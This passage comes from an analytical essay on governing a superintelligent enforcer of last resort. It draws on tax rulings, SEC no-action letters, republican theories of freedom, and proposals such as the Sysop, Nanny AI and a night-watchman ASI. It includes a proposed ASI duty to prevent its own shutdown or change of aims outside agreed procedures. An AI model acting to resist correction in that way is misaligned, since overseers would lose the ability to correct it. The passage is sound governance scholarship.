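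The low audit rate matters even more, because a 1% chance of an audit adds only about $480 to the average bill of a taxpayer who claims the lower tax without asking. That is far less than the $10,000 that a ruling cost in 2007. A taxpayer who acts on a reasonable reading of unclear law also seldom faces a penalty.

Spin-offs are an exception. Givati expects companies to ask for a ruling first, because a mistake can be very expensive and very likely to make shareholders sue. Spin-offs and transactions by private foundations, which face similar risks, accounted for 123 of the 2007 rulings.

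Givati infers taxpayers' motives from their incentives rather than from asking them. The argument explains why rulings are rare better than it explains why their number fell by three-quarters after 1981, a year when they were still free. The fee introduced later probably explains some of the decline, although the number of rulings stayed roughly constant from 1993 to 2006 while the fee kept rising.

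### When the SEC stopped answering

On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would no longer assess most requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion. If a company declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff would send a letter saying they did not object, based solely on that declaration. About 95% of notices included the declaration, even though the staff expressed no view in the letter on whether the company was right.

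Companies filed 170 notices by June 1, 2026, compared with 360 requests in the same period a year earlier, according to Cooley's *Proxy Season Recap* (2026), although some investors had feared that companies would throw out most proposals. Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026) concluded in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* that companies were reluctant to exclude proposals without the SEC's backing. Gerber and Gim report that many companies accepted proposals they had reasonable grounds to exclude, because they worried about lawsuits and campaigns against their directors and expected many of the proposals to lose the vote anyway.

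The loss of advance approval seems to have discouraged companies from making requests much more than from excluding proposals. The number of proposals they excluded fell only from 192 to 174, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). Shareholders had also submitted fewer proposals, so the share that companies excluded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. Many of the earlier requests must therefore have failed or been unnecessary. A company had little to lose by trying a weak argument on the SEC's staff, but it had to be more careful when it might have to defend the argument in court.

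It also changed whose proposals companies excluded. The share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while one individual, John Chevedden, had submitted about 45% of the excluded proposals. Institutions could afford to sue. Such lawsuits had been rare (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *From No‑Action to Court Action*, 2026), but shareholders brought six in the 2026 season. Three settled. A judge ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include a New York State pension fund's proposal on deforestation, and judges refused similar orders in the other two cases.

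Other investors reacted mildly, despite companies' fears. At companies that had excluded proposals, the vast majority of governance committee chairs won more than 90% of the vote. Investors might have been harsher if companies had been less selective about which proposals they excluded.

On August 14, 2026, the staff stopped replying altogether, as they announced in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). In September the commission's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. State law and companies' own governing documents would then determine what shareholders could propose.

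### Websites that remove lawful posts

A safe harbor should reduce overcompliance, because people inside it don't have to guess what the authority will do. Whether it does so for everyone depends on which conduct it protects. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites from paying damages when their users infringe copyright if, among other conditions, the sites promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a proper complaint. If the user objects, the site can restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues. A site that follows this procedure in good faith is generally not liable to the user for the removal, even if the material was lawful.

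Suppose a video will earn a site $5 in advertising but carries a 1% chance of $30,000 in damages. The expected damages are $300, so the site removes the video even though it is 99% likely to be harmless. In 2007 YouTube took down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song after the music company Universal complained. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, objected, and YouTube restored the video weeks later.

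*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examines a sample from more than 100 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests pointed to material that did not match the copyrighted work, and about 28% had features that cast doubt on their validity. These percentages describe requests, not removals, but some websites told the researchers that they removed material when they were unsure.

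The law may still have reduced overcompliance overall, since unprotected websites might have refused to host users' videos at all. But it gives a site much more certainty when it removes material than when it keeps it. An enforcer of last resort that wanted suppliers to keep serving vaccine laboratories could do the reverse and protect any supplier that filled an order after making specified checks, so that a cautious supplier would have no need to refuse.

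### From advice to licensing

Rule 14a-8 never required companies to get the SEC staff's approval, and the SEC had acknowledged since 1976 that its staff did not have to reply to companies' notices. Yet companies came to rely on the staff's informal advice and hesitated to act without it. Letter rulings, by contrast, have mostly stayed optional, largely because they are expensive to request and taxpayers can usually act safely without them.

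A superintelligent enforcer would remove most of the reasons Givati gives for not asking. If it already watched every laboratory, a request would attract no extra attention, and a laboratory that didn't ask could not hope for a less expert official to review its case later. The enforcer could answer within seconds at no charge. Like a company planning a spin-off, a laboratory would risk a great deal by guessing wrong, since it could lose its whole project, so most cautious directors would ask.

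Those who didn't ask would then begin to look suspicious. Suppose 10 of 100 laboratories are doing something dangerous. If 60 harmless ones obtain clearance, the dangerous ones make up a quarter of the remaining 40. If 80 harmless ones obtain it, the dangerous ones make up half of the remaining 20. Insurers, banks and scientific journals would have good reason to demand clearance, even from a laboratory whose work was plainly outside the enforcer's mandate, and the enforcer would become a general licensing office without having ordered anyone to apply.

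Such an office could also influence the plans it approved. IRS officials may tell a taxpayer that minor changes to a transaction would lead to a favorable ruling. This helps the taxpayer, but an enforcer that gave the same help to every laboratory would influence much lawful research. Researchers who expected to need its approval again might avoid criticizing it, as American companies did when they needed export licenses for encryption.

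### Keeping advice optional

One safeguard is to impose no penalty for acting without asking, and American tax law comes close to this. An enforcer could promise never to treat a failure to ask as evidence of guilt. It could keep this promise more easily than an insurer could, because it could look at the laboratory's work directly. To discourage insurers from demanding clearance for everything, it could refuse to rule on plans that the published rules clearly allowed. The IRS generally refuses such "comfort" rulings, except for spin-offs and some other corporate transactions.

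When an agency publishes its answers, one answer can guide many people. The IRS has released its letter rulings, without taxpayers' names, since 1977, after it lost two lawsuits over keeping them secret. Other taxpayers cannot formally rely on them, although courts often cite them. By contrast, the Federal Election Commission, which oversees American campaign finance, lets anyone rely on an advisory opinion if their plan is the same in all important respects as the one it addressed.

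Precedents are less informative if the refusals are missing. The IRS warns taxpayers before it rules against them so that they can withdraw. Between 2002 and 2006 it received an average of 1,652 requests a year and published an average of 1,332 rulings a year, and it attributed the difference to withdrawals. The published rulings therefore include many more approved plans than rejected ones. An enforcer could publish its refusals too, as long as they did not reveal how to make a weapon.

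Some agencies have to object by a deadline or let a plan proceed. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the US Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency stops it. This limits delay, but the company still has to apply, and officials who are short of time can refuse just to be safe. The IRS, by contrast, only has to make first contact within 21 days, and its silence never counts as consent. An AI would be unlikely to have a backlog, but a deadline would still keep it from discouraging a lawful project by delaying its answer.

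Anonymous questions would let people learn where a limit is without drawing attention to themselves. The IRS does not allow them for letter rulings. It will not hold a preliminary meeting unless it knows who the taxpayer is, and if no request follows, it may alert the officials who examine that taxpayer's returns. It also refuses to rule on hypothetical plans. An enforcer could instead offer a separate system that answers questions without recording who asked. That would be fairly safe for questions about the permitted size of a fermentation plant. But for questions about viruses, it could be as dangerous as publishing an exact list of prohibited changes, because an attacker could ask thousands of questions and piece the list together.

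## How to tell real self-government from nominal self-government

An enforcer could promise never to punish a laboratory for acting without clearance, keep that promise for a century, and still be able to break it at any time. Philosophers disagree about whether people living under such a promise would be free.

Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's goodwill. A government can coerce its citizens without dominating them only if they have effective and equal control over it. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) applies the idea to peoples, arguing that neither another state nor an international agency should dominate them.

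### How likely the interference is

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is and which options it would close. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) counts combinations of actions, because people who can do each of several things separately may be unable to do them together. He weights each combination by the chance that someone would prevent it.

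Suppose a small country wants to hold an army exercise, run a virus laboratory and criticize the enforcer. It can do one, two or all three, which makes seven combinations. If the enforcer would certainly close the laboratory of any country that criticized it, the country loses the two combinations that include both the laboratory and the criticism. Five remain, and the country can still do any one of the three things. If the chance of retaliation is only one in 1,000, weighting each combination by the chance that it stays available gives 5 + 2 × 0.999 = 6.998, so the country has lost almost nothing. Pettit would call the country dominated in both cases, as long as the enforcer could retaliate at will.

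In Carter's view, an enforcer reduces a country's freedom if it would in fact react, whether or not it has made a threat. A country that correctly anticipates retaliation is therefore no freer than one that receives a warning. A country that wrongly expects retaliation remains free to act, but it may still be acting unfreely. Carter takes this distinction partly from Felix Oppenheim, who held that people act unfreely when they act out of fear of a sanction. The distinction describes overcompliance well, as when a laboratory drops a lawful study because it has misjudged the enforcer. The laboratory was free to go ahead, but it gave up the study unfreely.

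Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, imagines someone strong enough to exploit everyone nearby but far too shy to do it. The neighbors do not adjust their behavior to this person's wishes, and Kramer thinks it misleading to call them severely unfree. He also points out that the officials of any state could, if they all agreed, take away any citizen's opportunities. So if freedom required independence from other people's wills, nobody under any government would have any freedom.

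Pettit would answer that citizens can control their officials. According to Goldwater, Pettit also holds that slaves are unfree because of what slavery is, regardless of what a particular master is likely to do. Kramer is more convincing about the recluse, but his example assumes that the neighbors know the recluse's character and feel no need to adjust their behavior. People under a restrained enforcer might not know that it was restrained.

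### Authority in exchange for order

The political scientist David Lake treats one state's authority over another as a matter of degree. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) describes an exchange in which a dominant state provides order, and weaker states obey the commands needed to maintain it and accept its right to give them. The more matters they accept commands on, the greater the hierarchy. For example, a state might accept that a protector can forbid it to ally with others, but not that the protector can order it into a war. Lake had earlier found that states in such relationships spend significantly less on defense relative to GDP, and concluded that they seem to trade some sovereignty for protection.

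On this account, a reliably restrained enforcer would have a narrow authority that people might reasonably accept in return for peace. Carter and Kramer would say it restricted people's freedom very little, apart from the wars and attacks it actually prevented. Pettit would say it dominated people unless they controlled it.

Lake's measures of hierarchy would not show whether a country's self-government is real. For American hierarchy between 1950 and 2000, he used the number of US troops in a country relative to its population and the number of the country's allies that were not also American allies. If a country welcomed the troops and sought no other allies, he took this as a sign that it thought American influence legitimate. But a country may also stop seeking allies because doing so has become dangerous, which fits Friedrich's warning that constraint hides behind apparent consent. Under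 a global enforcer, no country could have an ally outside the enforcer's reach, so the absence of such allies could not indicate whether a country was willing or afraid.

### Six conditions for a superintelligent authority

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a case close to the enforcer of last resort. An AI far more capable than any human institution has a constitutionally limited task, such as monitoring existential risks or verifying treaties. Other institutions keep all remaining powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, and sets six conditions, each of them necessary:

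- Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for its decisions.
- Accountability: it discloses what it does, answers to a competent body and faces consequences.
- Corrigibility: human institutions can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: the people it governs can effectively contest what it does.
- Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government cannot, and its scope stays limited.
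- Resilience: the rest of the system can function if it fails.

Rost thinks technical progress could decide whether the AI meets the conditions of accountability and corrigibility. The AI fails the other four conditions because of its structure, however well engineers build it. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. Several AIs could check one another, so that not everything depended on one machine, and an independent body could enforce the limits of the mandate. The limits would need enforcing even if the AI never overstepped them, since legislatures impressed by its work might keep voting to widen the mandate.

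Rost doubts that any institution could repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. When a central bank has too much power, legislators can narrow its mandate or replace its governors, and they understand inflation well enough to judge when they should. With a superintelligence, the domination comes from the gap in ability, so there is no office or procedure to reform. A legal right to override the AI would not help people who could not override it in practice. Rost adds that Pettit took for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has worked out what contesting a decision would mean when they don't.

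### Whether the verdict depends on Pettit

The finding on non-domination depends on Pettit's view of freedom, because Rost takes the condition from him. If Carter and Kramer are right, an enforcer that would almost never abuse its power takes away almost no freedom, however large that power is. The condition may also be too strict for any government to meet. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual, so someone is always dominated. Lovett and Pettit dispute this in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. If Simpson is right, a parliament would fail Pettit's test just as a superintelligence would.

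Rejecting Pettit would not reverse Rost's overall verdict, because the failure of legitimacy rests instead on John Rawls's requirement that governments justify their power by reasons citizens can assess. The gap in ability would also remain a problem. Carter and Kramer's approach requires an estimate of how likely the enforcer is to interfere, and people would have to base it on the enforcer's record. Rost notes that a superintelligence could foresee and shape the measures people used to judge it. People might therefore be free in Carter's sense but have no good way to find out.

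Rost also considers the objection that an AI defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the same standards, and central banks, for instance, largely meet the condition of accountability. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could have met them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied the six conditions to existing ways of governing AI and found that legitimacy and non-domination were strained most consistently, even for a simple sentencing algorithm that any trained statistician could have checked had its owner not kept it secret. Rost made all the ratings alone, so they are a starting point for other researchers.

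### Four things to look for

The answer to Pettit's question does not depend on how well an uncontrolled enforcer behaves. But people's actions can show whether they use the freedom that a mandate leaves them.

Defiance is the most direct evidence of real self-government. If governments know what the enforcer wants on a matter outside its mandate, sometimes do the opposite, and do not suffer for it, their self-government is real. The matter has to be one the enforcer cares about, because an enforcer that wanted to look harmless could tolerate trivial defiance. Both weak and strong countries should be able to refuse. Researchers would also have to look for quiet penalties, such as a permit that arrives a year late. If the enforcer wanted nothing outside its mandate, there would be nothing to defy, and researchers would need other evidence.

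One sign of real self-government is that similar communities have somewhat different policies, as they usually do when left to themselves. If ten countries with similar wealth and politics all gave up the same lawful research soon after the enforcer appeared, fear would be a plausible explanation, though they might also have copied one another or read the same alarming study. The differences also have to matter to someone, so ten countries that ban the same research in different words have not made different choices. Pettit (2026) similarly observes in *Domination and Subordination* that writing to a newspaper by letter and by email are not two options if nobody cares which one a person uses.

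Domestic politics can also reveal an enforcer's influence. Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes how a group within a weaker state adopts the policies a dominant state prefers in return for its support. A politician who warns that a rival's plan for an invasion would breach the enforcer's mandate is only citing the law. But if a politician invokes the enforcer against a rival's plan for a new school curriculum, and the warning ends the rival's career, people evidently believe that the enforcer's wishes count well beyond its mandate.

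Finally, conduct may change when the enforcer loses power or turns its attention elsewhere. A sudden change suggests that fear had been holding people back. If nothing changes, they may have already been doing what they wanted, or caution may have become a habit. Under a permanent enforcer, no one could observe this unless human institutions suspended the enforcer for a time, which would also give attackers an opportunity.

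The table applies these tests to the earlier cases.

| Case | Defiance outside the mandate | Differences between similar actors | Rivals who invoke the authority | Decline in power or attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European paper and PVC makers | No clear case | The two industries were too unlike to compare | None recorded | PVC makers' efforts proved ineffective once pressure eased; paper recycling did better |
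| Finland | Refusing joint exercises brought no known penalty; the 1958 coalition brought reprisals | Sweden expressed regret to Moscow over the Vilnius killings; Finland's president called them an internal matter | Often, through the Moscow card | Caution was greatest when the threat had already fallen, and some outlasted the Soviet Union |
| States near a nuclear weapon | Iran refused to give up enrichment and came under attack | Wide, but the states faced different threats and had different protectors | An Iranian lawmaker warned that even debating withdrawal from the treaty could bring harm | No clear case |
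| American cryptography | Researchers published and sued, mostly without penalty; companies were afraid to criticize | Netscape and Microsoft both spread 40-bit software at home | None recorded | Many servers still supported weak encryption 15 years after the rules eased |
| Writers and scholars of China | Little lies outside the party's claimed authority | Websites censored differently, and scholars' caution varied by field | None recorded | No decline to observe |
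| Internet users after the Snowden leaks | Most reading continued; the data do not show any consequences | Embarrassing searches fell abroad but not in the United States | None recorded | Surveillance did not end; public interest faded, but terrorism articles kept losing readers |

"None recorded" is weak evidence that no rivals invoked the authority, because most of the researchers were not looking for them. Finland may still be a special case, because its politicians were competing for offices that Moscow's approval could help them win.

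In both Finland and American cryptography, people who tested a limit often found more room than others had assumed. The penalties were heaviest where the stronger power thought its security was at stake, as with Iranian enrichment. This pattern fits Carter's account better than Pettit's, since the same authority left some options nearly safe and made others very dangerous. An authority can also treat groups differently, as when American officials left researchers substantive autonomy over publication but left companies that needed licenses only nominal autonomy.

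Restraint continued in Finland and on the internet's servers after its cause had gone, and distrust continued in East Germany after the Stasi had gone, though for different reasons. A researcher who looked only for a quick change after an authority weakened would have underestimated the authority's influence in all three cases.

### Wanting the same thing

It is hard to tell whether countries agree with an enforcer or simply obey it. Suppose a group of countries makes 1,000 decisions on matters outside the enforcer's mandate, and in 900 of them the countries want what the enforcer wants. If they never give way on the other 100, their decisions match its wishes 90% of the time. If they always give way, the figure is 100%. The two figures are close, but the countries are self-governing only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, outsiders would have to look at the 100 disagreements, and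 they may not know which decisions those were.

Several of the earlier cases include this kind of agreement. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never shown interest in acquiring nuclear weapons, and paper mills recycled partly because waste paper was worth buying. Counting them all as submissive would greatly exaggerate the authority's influence.

Agreement can also hide a loss of freedom. Carter discusses an ironic remark by Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, that anyone was free to write what he liked as long as he was not afraid of the concentration camp. Germans who had no wish to criticize the regime were not silenced by fear, so they were not acting unfreely. But the regime would have imprisoned them too if they had spoken out, so the threat closed the same options to them as to everyone else, which they would have noticed only if they had changed their minds.

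What people wanted before the enforcer arrived is some of the best evidence of whether their self-government is real, but it becomes less useful with time. A generation that grows up under an enforcer may sincerely lose interest in what their parents gave up out of caution, and interviews would then reveal no fear because these people would feel none. For example, Finnish pupils who learned from schoolbooks that independence had been a gift from Lenin could repeat this in good faith.

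## Proposals for a superintelligent night watchman, and whether accuracy would confine its influence

Writers on AI have proposed several versions of a superintelligent enforcer since 2001, often hoping that the people living under it would hardly notice it. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the Sysop, which would be a single operating system for the solar system. Yudkowsky began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have become computer programs and live peacefully in separate communities. He thought one aggressive community could end the peace. But if every community's defenses were unbeatable, nobody could rescue people whose own rulers tortured them. A Sysop underneath all the communities could stop both the aggressors and the torturers.

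People who disliked interference might never encounter the Sysop in ordinary life. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do whatever he likes with the matter he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but it is an early description of an enforcer that blocks a harmful act without punishing anyone.

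The writer Damien Broderick found the idea rather offensive. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a mailing-list message from December 2001, Yudkowsky replied that people fear minds because the only minds they have known are human. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics, and asked what difference it made which of the two protected people, "except to human psychology". That exception matters because the shadow of hierarchy works through human psychology. People don't try to please a law of physics or worry that it will change, but they would treat a superintelligence the same way only if they were sure of its motives. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes Yudkowsky's later vision of a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need it.

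In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build something better, and it would cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its broad mandate also included helping to abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel wanted it to be very reluctant to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This reluctance would protect popular activities better than unpopular ones. For example, it would do little to protect a virus laboratory that had broken no rule if most people feared such research.

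*Nanny AI* describes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel considered a similar objection implausible because his AI would not rapidly improve itself, and so would not have to keep its goals stable through such changes. The night watchman in the next proposal would improve itself repeatedly, so its supporters cannot give this reply.

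### A mandate to keep the peace

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out a much fuller mandate for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. The post's author works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and wrote it after a week at the research organization Forethought, which did not endorse it. The post dates from 2025 or later, since it mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025.

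The proposal is set in a scenario where the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war is possible, and engineers have learned how to make an AI trustworthy. The major powers would negotiate the watchman's duties, then check that its builders had trained it to follow them and left no back door. Nobody has built such a system, so the claims below about how people would react are inferences from the wording of the duties and from the historical cases.

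The watchman's main duty is to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, while national police deal with ordinary murders. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Most governments would know whether they were about to invade another country, since armies seldom cross borders by accident. But some cases would be doubtful, and one commenter asked what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a group facing genocide tried to secede. A government might also give up a lawful mission to rescue its citizens from a foreign civil war, because landing soldiers uninvited might look like an invasion.

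The author accepts that China might agree only if the mandate made an exception for Taiwan. This exception would be perfectly clear, and it would leave the Taiwanese to adjust to China's wishes without the watchman's protection.

The watchman would detect threats through what the author calls minimally intrusive surveillance. An invasion would be easy to spot, and a bioterrorist somewhat harder. People who make things that hide information, such as encryption software or sealed laboratories, might worry that the watchman would see them as obstructing it.

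The watchman would also stop anyone from building a superintelligence able to thwart it. It could forbid a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or audit the resulting model, perhaps overseeing the whole process. As it improved itself, it could safely permit more capable systems, so the limit would keep moving. A developer might not know before training whether a model would exceed the limit, so a company might settle for a smaller medical model than the watchman would have allowed. Developers would also need repeated approval, which would give them the same reason as American encryption companies to avoid criticizing whoever granted it.

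The watchman would also have a duty to prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. A campaign to retire it by those procedures would be lawful, and a study of how countries could manage without it presumably would be too. But a computer scientist looking for flaws in its design could easily be mistaken for a saboteur. If scientists avoided such work, the powers responsible for correcting the watchman would know less about when it needed correcting.

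The author also wants to prevent premature claims to space. If England had given the other major powers all of Canada in 1700 in exchange for everything in the Milky Way except Earth, the treaty would have no legitimacy today, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving up. For similar reasons, the watchman would stop Singapore from sending probes to colonize a region of space it had bought. The author has not worked out when claims should become acceptable, so a company planning to mine asteroids could not tell how long to wait. One commenter thought the watchman need not prevent such claims, since later powers would ignore them.

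The goal of preventing lock-in is even vaguer. The author's example is a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself permanently, but people also design many lawful arrangements to last. Germany's constitution, for instance, forbids amendments that would weaken its protection of human dignity. A country writing a new constitution might leave out such a guarantee if its lawyers could not tell which kinds of permanence the watchman would tolerate.

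Finally, the watchman would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics". For example, the United States could not pressure Muslim countries into a deal by threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad. Americans may lawfully draw such pictures, so the prohibition would depend on the purpose of the threat. A commenter noted that most negotiators use leverage that someone could call underhanded. A government might therefore drop a threat to raise tariffs or leave an alliance. It might also ask newspapers not to print an offensive cartoon during talks, in case the watchman took it for a threat. Diplomats negotiate every day, while few governments ever consider an invasion, so this duty could restrain far more people than the watchman's main duty of preventing invasions.

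### What happens when talks fail

Even a watchman that only prevented wars would affect negotiations about other things. A commenter on the post observed that war is now the last resort when countries cannot agree, and that if war is no longer possible, what replaces it matters a great deal. Negotiators call the option each side has if talks fail its best alternative to an agreement, and it determines how much that side can demand.

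Suppose two countries dispute an offshore gas field that would earn €100 billion if they developed it together. If talks fail, the stronger country may seize the field. After the costs of fighting, it expects to end up with €50 billion and the weaker country with €10 billion. A simple assumption in bargaining theory is that each side gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of whatever is left. Here €40 billion is left, so they settle on €70 billion for the stronger country and €30 billion for the weaker one.

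Now suppose a watchman makes the war impossible. If neither country may drill without an agreement, both get nothing when talks fail, so they settle on €50 billion each. But if each may keep the wells it already operates, and the stronger country's are worth €60 billion, they settle on €80 billion for the stronger country and €20 billion for the weaker. The weaker country gains €20 billion from the ban on war under the first rule and loses €10 billion under the second, and the watchman does not have to intervene in either case.

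The commenter thought that today's property rights, without war, might be a reasonable starting point on Earth, but that there was no similar starting point for unclaimed resources in space. Powerful countries might reject any version of the watchman that left them worse off than they expected to be without it. Before building it, the major powers might then have to settle many hard questions that the author hoped to leave to a wiser generation.

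Accuracy would not reduce this kind of influence. The countries in the example understand the limit and are not holding back from anything lawful. They bargain differently because they correctly predict how the watchman would act, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions describes.

### A watchman for every colony

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the night watchman idea to other stars. It develops a suggestion from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

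If one civilization conquered a galaxy, its neighbors might not find out for millions of years, so any punishment would come far too late. Every probe sent to settle another star system would therefore carry a watchman able to overpower anyone in the colony. It would protect property rights, prevent people from creating suffering on an enormous scale, and stop anyone from destroying the universe, if such destruction is physically possible. It could also stop settlers from wasting resources in a race to claim territory, a danger Bostrom cited in 2005 as a reason to want a singleton. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the watchman.

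Settlers could easily tell whether a departing probe carried a watchman, but it would be much harder for them to know what counts as prohibited suffering. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the supplement as acknowledging that advanced AI might have to reflect on exactly where torture and slavery begin. One unsolved question is what a negative experience is. A colony that wanted to run simulations containing simple creatures could not answer this itself, and might abandon harmless simulations to be safe.

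The rules could also change, since under Forethought's proposal the watchmen would adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it. News of the vote would take at least 1,000 years to reach a colony 1,000 light-years away. A settler planning a project lasting centuries would have to consider both what the local watchman allowed and what distant voters might already have prohibited.

Forethought suggests that the watchmen could also enforce contracts between people in different star systems, if asked, and collect taxes to pay for public goods such as scientific research. A watchman that collected taxes would have to look into people's wealth or production, and people would have a new reason to care what it thought of them.

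### Being right afterwards and being predictable beforehand

A superintelligent watchman might make far fewer mistakes than a court or a secret police force. In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, Kaplow (2015) imagines a legal system that decides every case correctly at no cost. Every harmful act brings the proper penalty, and nobody avoids a harmless act for fear of being wrongly punished. But Kaplow then argues that people choose how to act before a court decides, so its decisions can guide them only to the extent that they can predict what the court will do.

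In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) applied this to people who cause accidents. Suppose half the victims of careless driving lose €20,000 each and the other half lose €180,000. A driver cannot know in advance whom they might hit, so they expect to pay €100,000 for an accident whether the court awards every victim the average loss or measures each loss exactly. Measuring exactly may compensate victims more fairly, but it doesn't change how anyone drives.

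A company considering breaking a contract may be able to find out what its partner would lose. Suppose the company would gain €60,000, and the partner would lose either €20,000 or €180,000, with equal probability. If courts award the average loss, the company keeps the contract. If they award the exact loss, the company breaks the contract when the loss is €20,000 and is €40,000 ahead after paying damages. Because there is a one-in-two chance of this, the company would spend up to €20,000 to learn which loss to expect. Kaplow and Shavell note that accuracy can encourage people to inform themselves in this way.

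Accuracy about whether someone broke the law at all, which Kaplow and Shavell had studied earlier in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994), has a more direct benefit. Kaplow explains that it deters more harmful acts and discourages fewer harmless ones, because innocent people have less reason to fear a mistake. An enforcer that never erred would therefore reassure a laboratory, but only if the laboratory knew its work was permitted.

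In the driving example, accuracy that people cannot foresee does not change their behavior. Calfee and Craswell found that people may stop short of an uncertain limit when the consequences of crossing it are severe. The two results suggest that an enforcer could be right every time without reducing existing overcompliance at all. This is an inference, and nobody has tested it on an AI enforcer.

For example, suppose a laboratory wants to run ten studies, each worth €5 million. The watchman knows that nine are harmless and that one would produce a weapon. The laboratory knows that one of the ten is prohibited but not which one, and crossing the limit would cost it €60 million. Its average result from each study, in millions, would be

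0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5,

so it runs none of them. The watchman has made no mistakes, yet nine lawful studies are lost. If the watchman stopped one study in ten at random, the laboratory's calculation would be the same.

Accuracy can also mean judging a risk correctly rather than predicting the outcome. Kaplow points out that refusing permission for a dangerous activity can be right even if the activity is probably harmless. If a study would bring €5 million in benefits but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing €100 billion in damage, the expected damage is €10 million. A watchman that judged the risk perfectly would refuse every study of this kind, although 9,999 out of 10,000 would have done no harm. It could approve any of them only if it learned enough to identify the dangerous ones.

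Very fine distinctions can add to the difficulty if people cannot learn them. A superintelligence might permit one change to a virus and forbid a nearly identical one, for a reason no biologist had discovered. A cruder rule that banned both might leave biologists freer in practice, because they would know in advance which experiments were allowed.

### Answers, warnings and blocked actions

If the laboratory could ask which study was prohibited, it would run the other nine and earn €45 million. A superintelligence could answer immediately and for free, although a service that everyone used might gradually become a general licensing system. The answers would also have to remain valid, but the night watchman is supposed to keep improving itself, and a later version that understood viruses better might disagree with them. The later version could still honor the earlier answer for work already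 under way, unless the newly recognized danger was catastrophic, and compensate the laboratory if it had to stop the work.

The message to Russia in the forum post suggests another approach, in which the watchman always warns before it acts. The laboratory could then start all ten studies and drop one when the watchman objected. If the wasted preparation cost €1 million, the laboratory would still be €44 million better off. It would not need to understand the limit in advance, as long as it trusted the watchman to warn it in time.

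If the watchman reliably promised to warn people before acting, they could also take its silence as a sign that it tolerated what they had done. Finnish editors could never read the Soviet embassy's silence that way. If the Soviets had promised to object to every article they would not tolerate before taking any action, an editor who had heard nothing could have gone further the next time. The same should hold for laboratories and armies under a watchman, though this is an inference from the case of newspapers.

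Warnings would be less useful against sudden dangers unless the watchman could predict them. Public warnings could also do political damage, since a president warned about a lawful exercise that looked threatening might never recover from the accusation. Private warnings would avoid that, but rivals could then invent them, as Finnish politicians invented or exaggerated Soviet objections. The watchman could let anyone check whether it had issued a particular warning, if the recipient agreed.

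If a warning failed, the watchman could block the act without imposing a fine or prison sentence. People hold back much less when blocking stops only the prohibited part of a project, as the earlier laboratory model showed. The author's plan to destroy an invader's weapons goes further, because a country that lost its tanks for approaching Poland could not use them for any lawful purpose either. Its generals might therefore keep well away from the border. Disabling the tanks only until the army withdrew would do the country less harm and give its generals less reason for extra caution.

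### Surveillance, secrecy and the wish to please

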